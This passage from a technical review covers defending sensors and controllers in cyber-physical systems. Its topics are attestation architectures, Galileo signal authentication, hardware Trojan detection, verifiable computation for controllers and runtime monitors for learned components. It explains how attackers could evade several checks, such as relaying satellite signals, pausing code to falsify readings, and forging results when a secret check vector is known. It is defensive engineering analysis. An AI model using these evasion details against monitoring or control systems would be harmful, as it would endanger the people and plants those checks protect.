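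Their drone had two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensor, magnetometer and barometer. Each controller can combine its sensors' data into estimates of position and velocity, which would supply four of the filter's eight readings. A single compromised flight controller could therefore falsify four readings, but the guarantee covers only one.

The hardware flights had even less redundancy, because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. The researchers altered one copy in software. A real attack on the satellite receiver would have changed both copies in the same way, so the filter would have found no conflict between them. The tests show that the filter can handle one corrupted data channel, but they give little evidence about attacks on the physical sensors. Tan and colleagues plan to test two independent sets of sensors and physical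 attacks.

Engineers can account for shared components by counting groups of readings instead of individual ones. Mao and colleagues' definition of a sensor permits this, because one sensor may supply several readings. If each of the drone's flight controllers counts as one sensor and at most one is false, there are two plausible states, as with the range readings of 50 and 65 m. Determining the state uniquely would require a third, independent group. Even separate receivers may not be independent, since one transmitter could send false satellite signals to all of them. Ten range sensors that share a bus count as one sensor against an attacker who controls that bus.

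## Attestation of sensors and controllers

The filters in the previous section need a limit on how many sensors are false. Engineers have to estimate that limit, and remote attestation can give them some evidence for it. Remote attestation proves cryptographically to a remote party what software a device holds or has run, so it can expose a sensor or controller whose software an intruder has altered. A signature on the device's messages can't do that, because a device infected as the controllers were in the Stuxnet attack can still validly sign false values.

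### One attestation exchange

Researchers call the device the prover and the remote party the verifier. The proof comes from the device's root of trust, the small hardware or software part whose correctness attestation takes for granted. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, describe how this works in VRASED, an attestation system for very small processors:

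1. The verifier sends a challenge, a number it has not used before.
2. The root of trust, a program in read-only memory, derives a one-time key from the challenge and a secret key K, which the device and the verifier share.
3. It uses the one-time key to compute a short fingerprint H of the device's program memory.
4. The verifier computes the fingerprint of its own copy of the correct software and compares the two.

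The fingerprint is

H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory)

where KDF is the function that derives the one-time key and HMAC is a standard function for keyed fingerprints. Changing a single bit of the memory changes H, and malware without K cannot compute the right value. The challenge matters because an intruder could otherwise record a correct answer before infecting the device and send it again later, as Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, point out. VRASED also has a small hardware monitor beside the processor, which resets the device if other software tries to read K or interfere with the measurement.

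A match proves that the measured memory held the expected software while the root of trust was measuring it. If the verifier sends a challenge once an hour and the measurement takes a second, malware could control the device for the rest of the hour, restore the original software when a challenge arrives, and reinstall itself afterwards from memory that the root of trust does not measure. A match also does not show that the expected software ever ran, or that it produced a reading sent with the answer.

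### Proving that code ran

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed APEX, originally called VAPE, to close this gap for one chosen piece of code. An earlier design, SMART, measured the code and then jumped to its first instruction, which proved only that the code had started. APEX measures the code after running it.

A second hardware monitor controls a one-bit flag that no software can write. The monitor sets the flag to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of the chosen code. It clears the flag if anything interrupts the code, if the processor leaves the code before its last instruction, or if other software or hardware changes the code or its output. The root of trust then computes a fingerprint of the code, output, challenge and flag, and the verifier accepts it only if the flag was 1.

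Suppose malware on a fire sensor tries to report 21 °C when the room is at 80 °C. If it runs its own code and then restores the genuine code for the measurement, the restoration clears the flag. Overwriting the genuine code's output also clears it. Reusing a genuine run from before the fire would require storing the new challenge in memory that the monitor watches, which clears the flag too. The malware therefore cannot send a valid proof, and the verifier will notice that none has arrived.

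The trusted base contains the program in read-only memory, its key, the two hardware monitors, the verifier and the processor, which is assumed to follow its specification. All other software on the device may be hostile. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the hardware has the required properties. A second tool proved that these properties together make the flag trustworthy, and a mathematical argument shows that forging a proof would require breaking VRASED.

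The prototype used an MSP430, a 16-bit processor found in cheap sensors. The table counts logic cells and registers, the basic building blocks of the hardware:

| | Logic cells | Registers | Reserved memory | Properties checked | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor alone | 1,904 | 691 | 0 | – | – |
| With VRASED | 1,964 | 721 | 2,332 bytes | 10 | 0.4 s |
| With VRASED and APEX | 2,206 | 735 | 2,341 bytes | 20 | 184 s |

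The two monitors together add 16% to the logic and 6% to the registers. The chosen code runs at its normal speed, but measuring 8 kilobytes of code and output takes about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz. If the time is proportional to the size, measuring 450 bytes takes about 50 milliseconds, which is the whole control period for a system that needs 20 readings a second.

The code must also run without interruption, because on such a simple processor any other program could change its data during a pause. In the researchers' fire sensor, one provable function switches a buzzer on, waits two seconds and switches it off, and the processor can do nothing else during the wait. The proof shows that the function sent the right signals to the buzzer's port, but the buzzer could still be broken or disconnected.

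### Recording the path through the program

APEX proves that the chosen code ran, but that code may contain bugs. An attacker who can send it a carefully built input may be able to exploit a bug to change the order in which instructions run, without altering the code. Control-flow attestation addresses this by recording the path execution took.

*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that calls one of two functions, depending on whether the user is authorised. The program has six blocks, A to F, and only two legitimate paths, A-B-E-D and A-C-F-D. A bug in block E lets an attacker overwrite the return address, so the program continues at C instead of D. The path becomes A-B-E-C-F-D, and both functions run. The fingerprint of the program is still correct, but the log contains a jump from E to C that the program does not allow.

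The log does not expose attacks that change only data. For example, if an attacker overwrites a scaling factor so that a range sensor reports 65 m instead of 50 m, the program can follow the same path as before.

Recording every jump in dedicated hardware takes a lot of logic and memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compared APEX with three systems that do this. The least demanding, LiteHAX, would roughly double the logic of an MSP430, increase its registers by about 300% and need 150 kilobytes of memory, although the processor can address only 64. TRACES avoids new hardware by using TrustZone-M, a feature of some commercial Arm processors that separates a secure area from ordinary software. Engineers add an instruction before each relevant jump in the ordinary program so code in the secure area can log the jump. The trusted base therefore includes TrustZone-M, the code in the secure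 area and its keys. Caulfield and colleagues support the design with a systematic analysis of possible attacks.

A compromised device could refuse to send its log. The verifier would then know that something was wrong but not what. TRACES therefore takes control of the processor at set times, when the program ends, and whenever the log is full. It sends the log and pauses the program until the verifier replies. If the verifier finds an attack, the secure code can shut down the device, erase its data, or replace the faulty software.

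Making a program wait for a reply is useful for investigating a compromised sensor, but it can be dangerous in a control loop. If the reply takes half a second, a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 10 m while the program waits. An attacker who blocks the network can keep the program waiting indefinitely. A plant that uses this method needs a fallback controller on another processor, or one that can run in the secure area during the wait.

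### Proofs that allow interruptions

Many controllers run several tasks on one processor, each with a deadline, and a task that blocks the others to produce a proof of its execution could make them late. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, present PEARTS, which lets other tasks interrupt the code whose execution is being proved and records what they do. It also uses TrustZone-M and works with an unmodified version of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small real-time devices.

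Whenever another task interrupts the function whose execution is being proven, the secure code closes off the memory and devices that function is using. If the other task tries to access them, the secure code logs the attempt and then allows it, since blocking an urgent task could be worse than losing a reading. The final report contains the function's fingerprint, its output, any interference, and when and where each interruption occurred. The verifier rejects the output if another task interfered or a pause was too long.

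The timing matters because a pause can falsify a reading without changing any data. For example, an ultrasonic range sensor calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If the program measures that time in software, an attacker can add about 1.7 m to the distance by pausing the program for 10 milliseconds just as the echo arrives. With PEARTS, the verifier can see the pause in the report.

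The trusted base includes the 569 lines of secure code, the TrustZone-M hardware and the signing key, but not FreeRTOS or the other tasks. Joia Neto and colleagues argue that the design is secure by considering each attack in turn, but they do not give a machine-checked proof like the one for APEX. They also assume that the operating system may contain exploitable bugs but is not malicious by design.

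PEARTS was tested on a 110 MHz commercial processor with five sensor programs and three standard benchmark programs. With one task running, the function whose execution was being proven took 10.6 to 19.8% longer than without PEARTS. With eight competing tasks, it took 11.6 to 26.8% longer. Starting the proof took less than 0.08 milliseconds and finishing it took at most 0.14 milliseconds. Both times are far shorter than on the MSP430, partly because this processor has dedicated circuits for cryptography. The secure code occupies about 4 kilobytes, and the prototype reserves another 2.4 kilobytes for logs and report data.

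Other tasks also slowed down, by 10.5 to 16.1% in the tests. Engineers therefore need to leave enough spare time in the schedule to meet every deadline while a proof is running. PEARTS lets the verifier recognise a late or missing result, but it does not guarantee that a compromised operating system will run the function on time, or at all.

### From the room to the signed message

A proof of execution covers only part of the path a sensor reading takes. In a thermometer, the air warms a transducer, whose electrical resistance or voltage changes with temperature. A converter turns the voltage into a number and stores it at a fixed memory address. A small program called the driver reads the number from that address and converts it to degrees. The device then signs the result and sends it to the monitor.

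| Step | Possible cause of a false reading | Does attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Air around the transducer | Someone holds a lighter under it | No |
| Transducer and wiring | It drifts with age, or someone replaces it | No |
| Converter | Its circuit is faulty | No |
| Converter settings | Another program changes them during the reading | Yes, with PEARTS |
| Driver | Malware replaces the code or its output | Yes, with a proof of execution |
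| Message | Someone alters it or sends an old one | Yes |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe sensors built with APEX as ones that "cannot lie". This is true only of the software. If someone heats the thermometer to 60 °C in a room at 21 °C, the genuine driver reads the genuine converter, and the device produces a valid proof for 60 °C. The proof establishes what number the converter delivered, but not whether it matches the room's temperature. Some physical tests, such as the random pauses in radar transmission described earlier, can check part of the path between the physical quantity and the converter.

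If a sensor's driver uses calibration data stored outside the measured memory, malware can change the data without affecting the attestation proof. Stuxnet probably tampered with the calibration of pressure sensors, which shows why the measurement has to include this data. The verifier also needs the correct calibration values for each sensor, because they usually differ between sensors.

The same limits apply when a monitor uses attestation to decide which sensors to trust. Suppose the vehicle's two range sensors read 50 m and 65 m. If both supply valid proofs, one may still have received a false signal from outside, so both distances remain plausible. If only the 65 m sensor supplies a proof, the monitor still can't discard the 50 m reading, because an attacker may have blocked the proof from an uncompromised sensor. The vehicle should still brake for the obstacle at 50 m. Attestation can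 justify a smaller estimate of how many sensors an attacker might control through malware, but it doesn't reduce the number that someone could feed false physical signals.

### Controlling which software can read a sensor

Several of the attacks described earlier depend on reading the sensors. For example, an attacker who observes the readings for long enough can learn how to disable a safety filter. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, which prevents malware on the sensor device from accessing its readings. VERSA is designed to protect privacy and does not show that a reading is true.

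By default, no software on the device can read the sensor's port. To obtain a reading, a remote controller sends a program to run and a token, a keyed fingerprint of that program. VRASED checks the token against the program in memory. If they match, a hardware monitor opens the port for one uninterrupted run of the program, which can encrypt the result before it leaves the device. The program must erase its working data before it finishes. Any attempt by other software to read the port resets the device, which then erases its data memory before other software can run.

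APEX can record a violation for the verifier to find later, because the verifier can still reject a false reading. A leaked reading cannot be recalled, so VERSA has to prevent the violation. This makes VERSA easier to disrupt, because malware can keep resetting the device by trying to read the port, and an ordinary interrupt during an authorised run also resets it. The VERSA researchers exclude attacks on availability from their security claims and warn that the resets could harm systems with real-time deadlines.

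Like the APEX paper, the VERSA paper checks the hardware with a model checker and proves that breaking VERSA would require breaking VRASED. It reports a checking time of nearly four hours in its main results but about five minutes in an appendix. The added hardware, including VRASED, increases the processor's logic by 14% and its registers by 7%. Checking a token took between 100 and 200 milliseconds for three small programs at 10 MHz.

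The device must also store the number of the last token it accepted, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The flash memory that holds this number typically survives at least 10,000 writes. At one authorised reading a minute, a single block could reach that limit in a week, so a device that takes frequent readings needs to rotate between blocks or use more durable memory.

### Signed signals from satellites

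In satellite navigation, the source of the signal can authenticate it instead. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, does this with a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which began initial service in July 2025 after several years of testing.

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts a message with its orbit and the time. With OSNMA, it also broadcasts a short tag computed from the message with a secret key. About 30 seconds later, Galileo publishes the key, and receivers use it to check the tag. They can verify that the key is genuine because it is mathematically linked to earlier keys, in a chain that starts from a digitally signed key. Only Galileo can compute a valid tag before the key is public, but anyone can afterwards, so a receiver needs a roughly accurate clock of its own to reject tags that arrive too late.

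A receiver needs only public information to check OSNMA signatures, so OSNMA, unlike the attestation systems, does not require a secret key in every receiver. An attacker who can replace that information or alter the receiver's software can still falsify the position the receiver reports.

The tags protect the contents of the satellites' messages, but a receiver calculates its position from the messages' arrival times. Delaying a signal by a tenth of a microsecond makes its satellite seem 30 m further away, the distance radio travels in that time. An attacker who delays the genuine signals of different satellites by different amounts can shift the calculated position while every tag stays valid. The check on late tags does not detect this, because it allows delays of many seconds and the attacker needs less than a microsecond.

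A simpler attack needs no control over individual satellites. Suppose an antenna 30 m behind the vehicle picks up all the signals, and a transmitter relays them to the vehicle's receiver strongly enough to drown out the direct ones. The relay delays every signal equally, which has the same effect as an error in the receiver's clock, so the receiver corrects for the delay and calculates the antenna's position instead of the vehicle's. A monitor that uses this position will overestimate the distance to a mapped obstacle directly ahead by 30 m.

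A receiver may notice a sudden jump in its position or clock error, and it can also compare its position with the speedometer, as in the earlier section on residuals. But an attacker who introduces the change gradually can stay within the tolerance of these checks. As with the heated thermometer, the messages are genuine but the physical measurement is misleading.

### Tampering, keys and learned controllers

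APEX, PEARTS and VERSA all exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Banks and colleagues report that attestation methods generally do this, because a protocol cannot prevent someone from opening the device. This is a serious limitation for sensors in unattended places, such as the substations of the Polish wind and solar farms. An attacker who extracts a sensor's key can use another computer to sign invented readings and produce valid proofs for them.

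Defenders of the assumption reply that physical protection is a separate problem with its own solutions, such as tamper-resistant coatings and circuits that make it harder to infer a key from a chip's power consumption. These measures add cost to devices that designers chose partly because they were cheap. Still, if every device has a different key, attestation forces an attacker to visit each sensor instead of infecting thousands over a network.

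The systems assume that someone installs those keys safely before deployment, but the plant must keep managing them as sensors are repaired or replaced and records are lost. Where the device and the verifier share a secret key, an intruder who breaks into the verifier can forge proofs for every device it checks. The PEARTS design allows digital signatures instead, so the verifier needs only public keys, but the prototype used a shared-key method. Every software update also changes the correct fingerprint, so a verifier with an outdated list will reject healthy devices and may accept an old version with a known flaw.

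Operators must also decide what to do when a device fails attestation. Attestation protocols often treat a device that does not respond as compromised. Banks and colleagues note that this is not enough for a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where ignoring a device may cause harm. For a plant that needs constant control, failed attestation should trigger a fallback that can keep the plant safe without that device.

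The verifier can check that a learned controller holds exactly the weights (the numbers produced by training) that engineers approved, which would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the model. However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the approved model is present, and that model may brake too late in fog or contain hidden behaviour from training. Engineers can in principle inspect or formally verify the code of ordinary software before approving its fingerprint, but they have no comparable way to establish that a large neural network is safe in every situation.

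Large models also take longer to measure. If a processor can fingerprint one gigabyte a second, a 14-gigabyte model takes 14 seconds, far too long to repeat before every command. Engineers could measure the model once when it loads, but they would have to trust the hardware and software that protect it in memory afterwards. The next section covers the other methods needed to show that the processor calculated the model's output correctly.

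In a runtime assurance design, the monitor and the fallback are better targets for attestation than the learned controller. The safety guarantee holds whatever command the controller sends, but it fails if someone alters the monitor. The monitor is also usually much smaller than the controller, so engineers can verify its code and then use attestation to check that the vehicle has the verified version.

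## Compromised processors and chips

Attestation can prove that a vehicle's monitor holds the verified program, but not that the processor executes it correctly. A processor with a malicious circuit can hold the right program and still compute a stopping distance of 20 m when the correct distance is 40 m. Restarting the computer removes malicious software but not the circuit, and a hypervisor runs on the same chip, so the circuit can affect it too.

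Runtime assurance tolerates a malicious circuit in the controller's chip, but not one in the monitor's. Engineers can look for such circuits before deployment, use separate hardware to check the processor while it runs, or check the results of its calculations.

### Triggers and tests

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip made during design or manufacture. It usually consists of a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which leaks a key, stops the chip or alters a result. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (Maragkou and Jantsch, 2023) gives the example of a k-bit counter that changes an output signal when it reaches 2^k − 1. If it counts the clock cycles of a 50 MHz processor, a 32-bit counter reaches that value after 86 seconds, and a 52-bit counter after almost three years.

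Acceptance tests can miss a Trojan that waits for a particular input. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second will need about 585 years on average to find it, which is longer than any acceptance test runs. An attacker who knows the number can send it at any time.

Chip designers often buy ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, from other companies and have a foundry manufacture the finished design. Maragkou and Jantsch point out that a Trojan in a purchased block spreads to every chip that uses the block, whereas a malicious foundry has to reverse-engineer each design it wants to alter. Some tools can check whether sensitive data, such as a secret key, could reach an output. But most of the tools Maragkou and Jantsch review need the block's internal design, which vendors usually lock to prevent copying.

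There is little public evidence of hardware Trojans in real attacks. Reports that a hidden kill switch disabled Syrian radar during an Israeli air strike in 2007 are well known but unconfirmed. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) cites a better-documented case, the Rosenbridge backdoor in the VIA C3, a commercial processor. A particular sequence of instructions gave a program access to the processor's privileged mode. This shows that a product on sale can contain such a mechanism, but not that anyone added it to attack customers.

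### Comparison with a known-good chip

Side-channel analysis measures physical effects of a chip's operation, such as power consumption, signal delays and radio emissions. Testers compare these measurements with those from a chip they believe to be genuine. The comparison can reveal a Trojan that has not yet activated, because a Trojan's trigger circuit draws some current and slightly delays the signals it monitors even when idle. A harmless defect can also cause a large difference between the two chips.

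A match is weaker evidence, because genuine chips differ slightly from one another. Suppose their power consumption varies by 5%, and a Trojan adds 100 gates to a chip that has a million. If power is proportional to the number of gates, the Trojan raises consumption by 0.01%. Averaging many measurements removes the instrument's noise but not the variation between chips. Testers are more likely to detect the Trojan if they activate one small region at a time, because it would add 10% to the consumption of a region of 1,000 gates.

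They also need a chip that is known to be genuine. One way to find one is to measure a few samples, then take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the design. This destroys the samples, but their measurements remain as a reference. This method helps if the foundry altered only some of the chips. If the Trojan came with a purchased design block, it is part of the design, so every sample contains it and there is no genuine chip to compare with.

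### A checker between processor and memory

Separate hardware can check for the effects of a Trojan during operation, without having to activate the Trojan first. In one early design, a checker tests whether each instruction is valid and takes the expected number of clock cycles. According to Palumbo and Salvador, such a checker does not detect when a processor executes valid instructions from the wrong program.

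Their own checker sits between the processor and the memory that holds the program. When engineers install the program, the checker computes and stores a few check bits for each instruction and its address. During operation, it recomputes the check bits of every instruction the processor fetches and raises an alarm if they differ from the stored ones or if the address lies outside the program. The check bits come from Hamming codes, which computers commonly use to correct memory errors.

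Palumbo and Salvador tested the checker on a small processor running five programs, with 10,000 simulated Trojan activations. In one test the Trojan sent the processor to an address outside the program, and in the other it altered the instruction that the processor fetched. They compared three ways of dividing a 32-bit instruction into blocks, then combined the first and third:

| Blocks | Check bits | Wrong addresses missed | Altered instructions missed |
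|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 bits | 6 | 1.55% | 1.66% |
| Two of 16 bits | 10 | 3.12% | 3.07% |
| Four of 8 bits | 16 | 0% | 0.17% |
| Combined design | 22 | 0% | 0.17% |

The combined design raised no false alarms but missed about one altered instruction in 600, almost the same share as the four small blocks alone, although the detection rate given in the abstract is 100%. The checker adds 0.47% to the processor's logic and 0.24% to its registers. It does not slow the processor down, because it can run at 560 MHz and the processor runs at 50 MHz.

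These rates apply to random changes, whereas Palumbo and Salvador assume an attacker who knows the hardware fully. Because a 32-bit instruction has only 22 check bits, at least 1,024 different instruction words at the same address have the same check bits. An attacker can calculate these words and look for a useful one. A fingerprint that depends on a secret key would prevent this but would take more hardware and time.

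The checker also does not verify the order of instructions. Palumbo and Salvador acknowledge that a Trojan could halt the system by repeatedly fetching the same genuine instruction or by fetching a genuine jump too early. The checker does not examine what happens after the fetch either. If the processor's multiplier gives wrong answers, the stopping distance can be wrong even when every instruction is genuine.

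The design assumes that the attacker supplied one of the chip's blocks, and that the foundry and the team that assembled the chip are honest. A malicious foundry could alter the checker as well. The program must be clean when the checker records it, and an attacker must not be able to switch the checker back to recording. The paper leaves open how the system should respond to an alarm, but mentions an interrupt that the operating system handles. In a vehicle, the alarm should instead go to a fallback controller on another chip, because the operating system runs on the suspect processor.

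### Holding outputs back for inspection

An alarm that comes after a dangerous command has reached the actuators may be too late. In August 2026, Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, described a design that delays each output until separate hardware has inspected the execution behind it. It has three parts:

1. A trace unit in the processor sends out a compressed record of the jumps the program makes. Many Arm and Intel processors already have such a unit.
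2. A separate monitoring engine reconstructs the program's path and compares it with a validated model. It looks for jumps to forbidden addresses, steps in the wrong order, loops that repeat too often and functions that return to the wrong place.
3. A buffer holds the output for a fixed time or until the engine has finished. It then releases the output, unless the engine has found a deviation.

In one example, a login service should open a session only after checking a password and a second proof of identity. An intruder exploits a bug to jump from a logging step to injected code, which opens a session without the second check. The code also rewrites the software log, so an analyst reading it would conclude that someone had misconfigured a maintenance function. The hardware trace still contains the forbidden jump and shows that the second check never ran.

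Sachenbacher and colleagues worked through this example on paper. They have built parts of the system but have not fully integrated them, and they report no detection rates or delays. The delay would matter in a control loop. If the buffer added 0.1 s to the half-second braking delay in the earlier example, the switching distance would rise from 54.35 m to about 57.3 m. Blocking an output also leaves the plant without a new command, so the fallback must have its own path to the actuators.

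The trusted base includes the monitoring engine, the buffer, the model and the trace unit. The trace unit is part of the processor it observes, so a Trojan there could falsify the record. The design is therefore better suited to catching software intruders than hardware Trojans. Like control-flow attestation, it misses attacks that change only data and keep the program on a permitted path. The trace may have gaps if its buffer overflows.

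Sachenbacher and colleagues consider continuous inspection of the trace unrealistic because of the computing power and bandwidth it needs, so they plan to turn it on only when software monitoring finds something suspicious. An intruder who deceives the software monitor could then keep the hardware inspection off, and the outputs would leave uninspected.

### Checking a result with a secret vector

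Another approach is to check the processor's result, regardless of how the processor computed it. One way is to repeat the calculation on a second processor and compare the results. The second processor should have an independent design, because two identical chips may contain the same Trojan.

For controllers that multiply by a matrix, a method that Freivalds published in 1979 takes less work. Schlor and Allgöwer (2026), in *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control*, note that Cheon and colleagues proposed it for checking controllers in 2020. Suppose an untrusted processor computes the command u = Kx from the state x and a fixed matrix K. A small trusted device near the actuators holds a secret random vector r and has computed rK in advance. For each command it compares

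ru with (rK)x

The two are equal if u is correct, because r(Kx) = (rK)x.

For example, suppose K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and x is (4, 5). The correct command is u = (13, 19). If r is (3, 7), then rK is (13, 24), and both sides of the comparison equal 172. If the processor returns (13, 18), the left side is 165 and the device rejects the command. But the wrong command (20, 16) also gives 172, so the device accepts it.

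To find the probability of such a miss, let d = u − Kx be the error in the command. The device accepts the command only if rd = 0. At least one component of d is not zero, and once the other components of r are fixed, only one value of the matching component of r makes rd zero. If each component of r is chosen at random from q different numbers, the probability of a miss is therefore at most 1/q. This bound is one half if the components are 0s and 1s, and 20 independent vectors of this kind lower it to about one in a million. A single vector of random 32-bit numbers lowers it to about one in 4.3 billion.

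The bound holds only while r is secret. An attacker who knew that r was (3, 7) could add any multiple of (7, −3) to the command without being detected. Engineers will want to reuse r because computing a new rK takes as many multiplications as computing u, but if they do, an error that passes once will pass every time. The device should switch to the fallback after the first rejection. Otherwise, an attacker who tried 20 commands a second for a year would have up to about a 15% chance of getting a wrong one accepted, even with 32-bit numbers.

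The method saves no work for the small controller above, because the check and the original calculation each take four multiplications. It saves a lot of work for the large matrices in a neural network. Multiplying 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications, while the check takes 8,192. The trusted device also needs each layer's inputs and outputs, and has to calculate the simpler steps between layers itself. The arithmetic should be exact, because a tolerance for rounding would also let small deliberate errors through.

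### Test inputs mixed with real ones

*A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems* (Stabile, Lucia and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use hidden test inputs to check a controller running on a remote computer that the plant's owner does not trust. The plant encrypts its readings with a homomorphic scheme, which lets the remote computer calculate with them without decrypting them.

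At each step, the plant combines the real readings with one or more test inputs whose correct outputs engineers have calculated in advance. It encrypts all the inputs afresh and shuffles them before sending them, so the attacker cannot tell which is real. The plant then decrypts the results and uses the real command only if every test output is correct. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose.

With n test inputs, an attacker must guess which of the n + 1 inputs is real to change only the real command, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 1) per step. With one test input, half of such attempts succeed at the first step, but only one in 1,024 remains undetected for ten steps, and on average one false command gets through before the plant detects the attack. Reducing the risk for each command to one in a million would take 999,999 test inputs, whereas a secret vector with large random components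 needs no extra inputs.

Stabile and colleagues tested the scheme on a small wheeled robot that followed a path at about 9 cm/s. A workstation acted as the remote computer, and the plant used one test input per step. These were the times:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Control period | 150 ms |
| Longest complete control loop, including encryption and communication | 63.1 ms |
| Extra time for the test input, on average | 3.2 ms |
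| Extra time for the test input, at most | under 5 ms |

After 30 seconds, the simulated attacker started returning the first output twice instead of calculating the second. The robot detected the attack at the first step and stopped, although it had only a 50% chance of detecting it that early. A missed command would have affected this robot for about 1.4 cm of travel, but a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 3 m in the same time. The encryption used a 1,024-bit key, while current standards require at least 2,048 bits for this type of key. A longer key would make each encryption several times slower.

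### Controllers with internal state

Many controllers store information from one step to the next, such as a running total of past errors. The robot's controller did too, but at every step the plant had to send the stored values to the remote computer and receive the updated ones. In June 2026, Schlor and Allgöwer proposed a way to keep these values on the remote computer.

Their test inputs are sine waves. A stable linear controller responds to a sine wave with another of the same frequency, and engineers can calculate the output wave's size and timing from the controller's equations. The plant can therefore predict the correct output without running a copy of the controller. It sends the controller several sine waves and several copies of the real readings in a secret order. It accepts a command only if all the copies give the same result and every wave comes back as predicted.

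An attacker has to change all the real copies and none of the waves. If there are c copies and n waves, the probability of picking the right ones is

1/C(c + n, c)

where C(c + n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from c + n. Five copies and five waves give one in 252, and ten of each give one in 184,756. The plant can't reshuffle at every step, however, because the internal states on the remote computer would have to move too. An attacker who guesses correctly can therefore send false commands until the plant next supplies new states in a new order.

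The attacker could also alter the controller's response to every frequency except the ones under test. Schlor and Allgöwer keep those frequencies secret, but they give no probability of detecting such an attack. They prove that replaying old outputs always fails, because the attacker cannot tell when the secret waves will repeat. This assumes exact calculation, but some homomorphic schemes introduce small errors that the plant has to tolerate. The paper contains no experiment.

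### Succinct proofs for flight and grid control

Succinct proofs work for more kinds of calculation, including nonlinear ones. The untrusted computer sends its result with a short proof that it calculated the result correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

To create the proof, the computer writes the calculation as a set of equations and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. If any equation fails, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at most at D points, so comparing them at a random point will almost certainly expose an error. With a degree of one million and 2^128 possible points, the chance of missing an error is negligible.

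*Verifiable Computing in Avionics for Assuring Computer-Integrity without Replication* (Reinhart, Luettig et al., 2023) applies such proofs to flight control. European rules allow a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours, while complex aircraft computers suffer hardware faults about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Checks within a single computer catch about 95% of faults, so even at the lower fault rate, undetected faults would occur about 500 times too often. To catch the rest, manufacturers run the same calculation on several computers and compare the outputs.

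In the alternative design, each sensor signs its reading together with a counter. The flight computer calculates the command and proves that the signatures and counters are valid, that it started from the state in which it ended the previous step, and that the command follows from the control law. The actuator checks the proof before it uses the command. It also keeps a fingerprint of the stored state from the previous step to detect changes to that state.

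Reinhart and colleagues demonstrated the design in the laboratory on a simplified pitch control system. Creating the proofs was the main difficulty. The University of Stuttgart's *Preventing Airplane Crashes with Cryptography* calls the additional computing power required "huge" and a major obstacle to practical use.

*SNARKs for Control System Safety and Security*, a later paper from the University of Stuttgart, describes a method that proves the inputs are authentic and the state is consistent without putting signatures or fingerprints through the proof's equations. It reports that proofs are created 89 times faster than with the baseline, and that checking takes 70% less time for signed inputs and 33% less for calculations with stored state. The researchers tested the method with a quadcopter's flight controller and concluded that it is feasible for simple control systems with moderate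 timing requirements. These ratios do not show whether a proof can be completed within a particular control period. With a period of 50 ms, for example, an 89-fold speed-up is enough only if the original method took less than about 4.5 seconds.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Approach for Verifying the Computational Integrity of Power Grid Controls* (Chang, Macwan and Murphy, 2022) avoids this time limit for power grids by checking most of the calculation later. During operation, the verifier makes only a few simple comparisons, such as whether each new value is within its limits. Afterwards, the controller proves that a whole series of steps was correct. A compromised controller could therefore send false values within the limits until the later check exposes them. The paper works through one small example with two state variables, 29 steps and an honest controller, and reports no proof or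 verification times.

### What a correct calculation leaves open

*State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between checking that a computer executed a given program and checking that the program meets its specification. Secret vectors, test inputs and succinct proofs check only the execution. For example, if the monitor's program assumes braking at 5 m/s² and the road is wet, the program will calculate too short a stopping distance, and a valid proof will show only that it ran as written.

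The inputs can also be wrong, and the proof for the resulting command will still be valid. For example, a range sensor might sign a reading of 65 m when the obstacle is 50 m away. Reinhart and colleagues exclude this case and rely on comparing several independent sensors.

The proof also does not show that the brakes carried out the command. The device that checks the proof should be as close to the actuator as possible, because malware between the two could replace the command after the check, much as Stuxnet took control of the valves. The device's own chip is part of the trusted base, but it needs much less computing power than the controller, so engineers can choose a simple chip from a supplier they trust. A compromised controller can still stop sending valid proofs, so the actuator needs a fallback source of commands that does not depend on the same processor.

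## Runtime monitors for learned components

A neural network can miss a stationary lorry even when the processor executes the network correctly. Engineers can't check the output against a specification, because nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a lorry. A monitor for a learned component therefore has to look for indirect signs of an error. It can examine the network's input, its output, or its activations (the numbers its layers compute in between). It can also compare the output with the result of another sensor or algorithm, or predict whether the plant is about to become unsafe.

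### Inputs, activations and outputs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

One monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed it. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees. The monitor gets the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects images taken outside the permitted ranges. These rules are simple enough to verify, but the trusted base then includes the other sensors.

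Another monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data that the network learned from:

1. Before deployment, it measures the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) of every training image.
2. It fits a distribution to each property and marks the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
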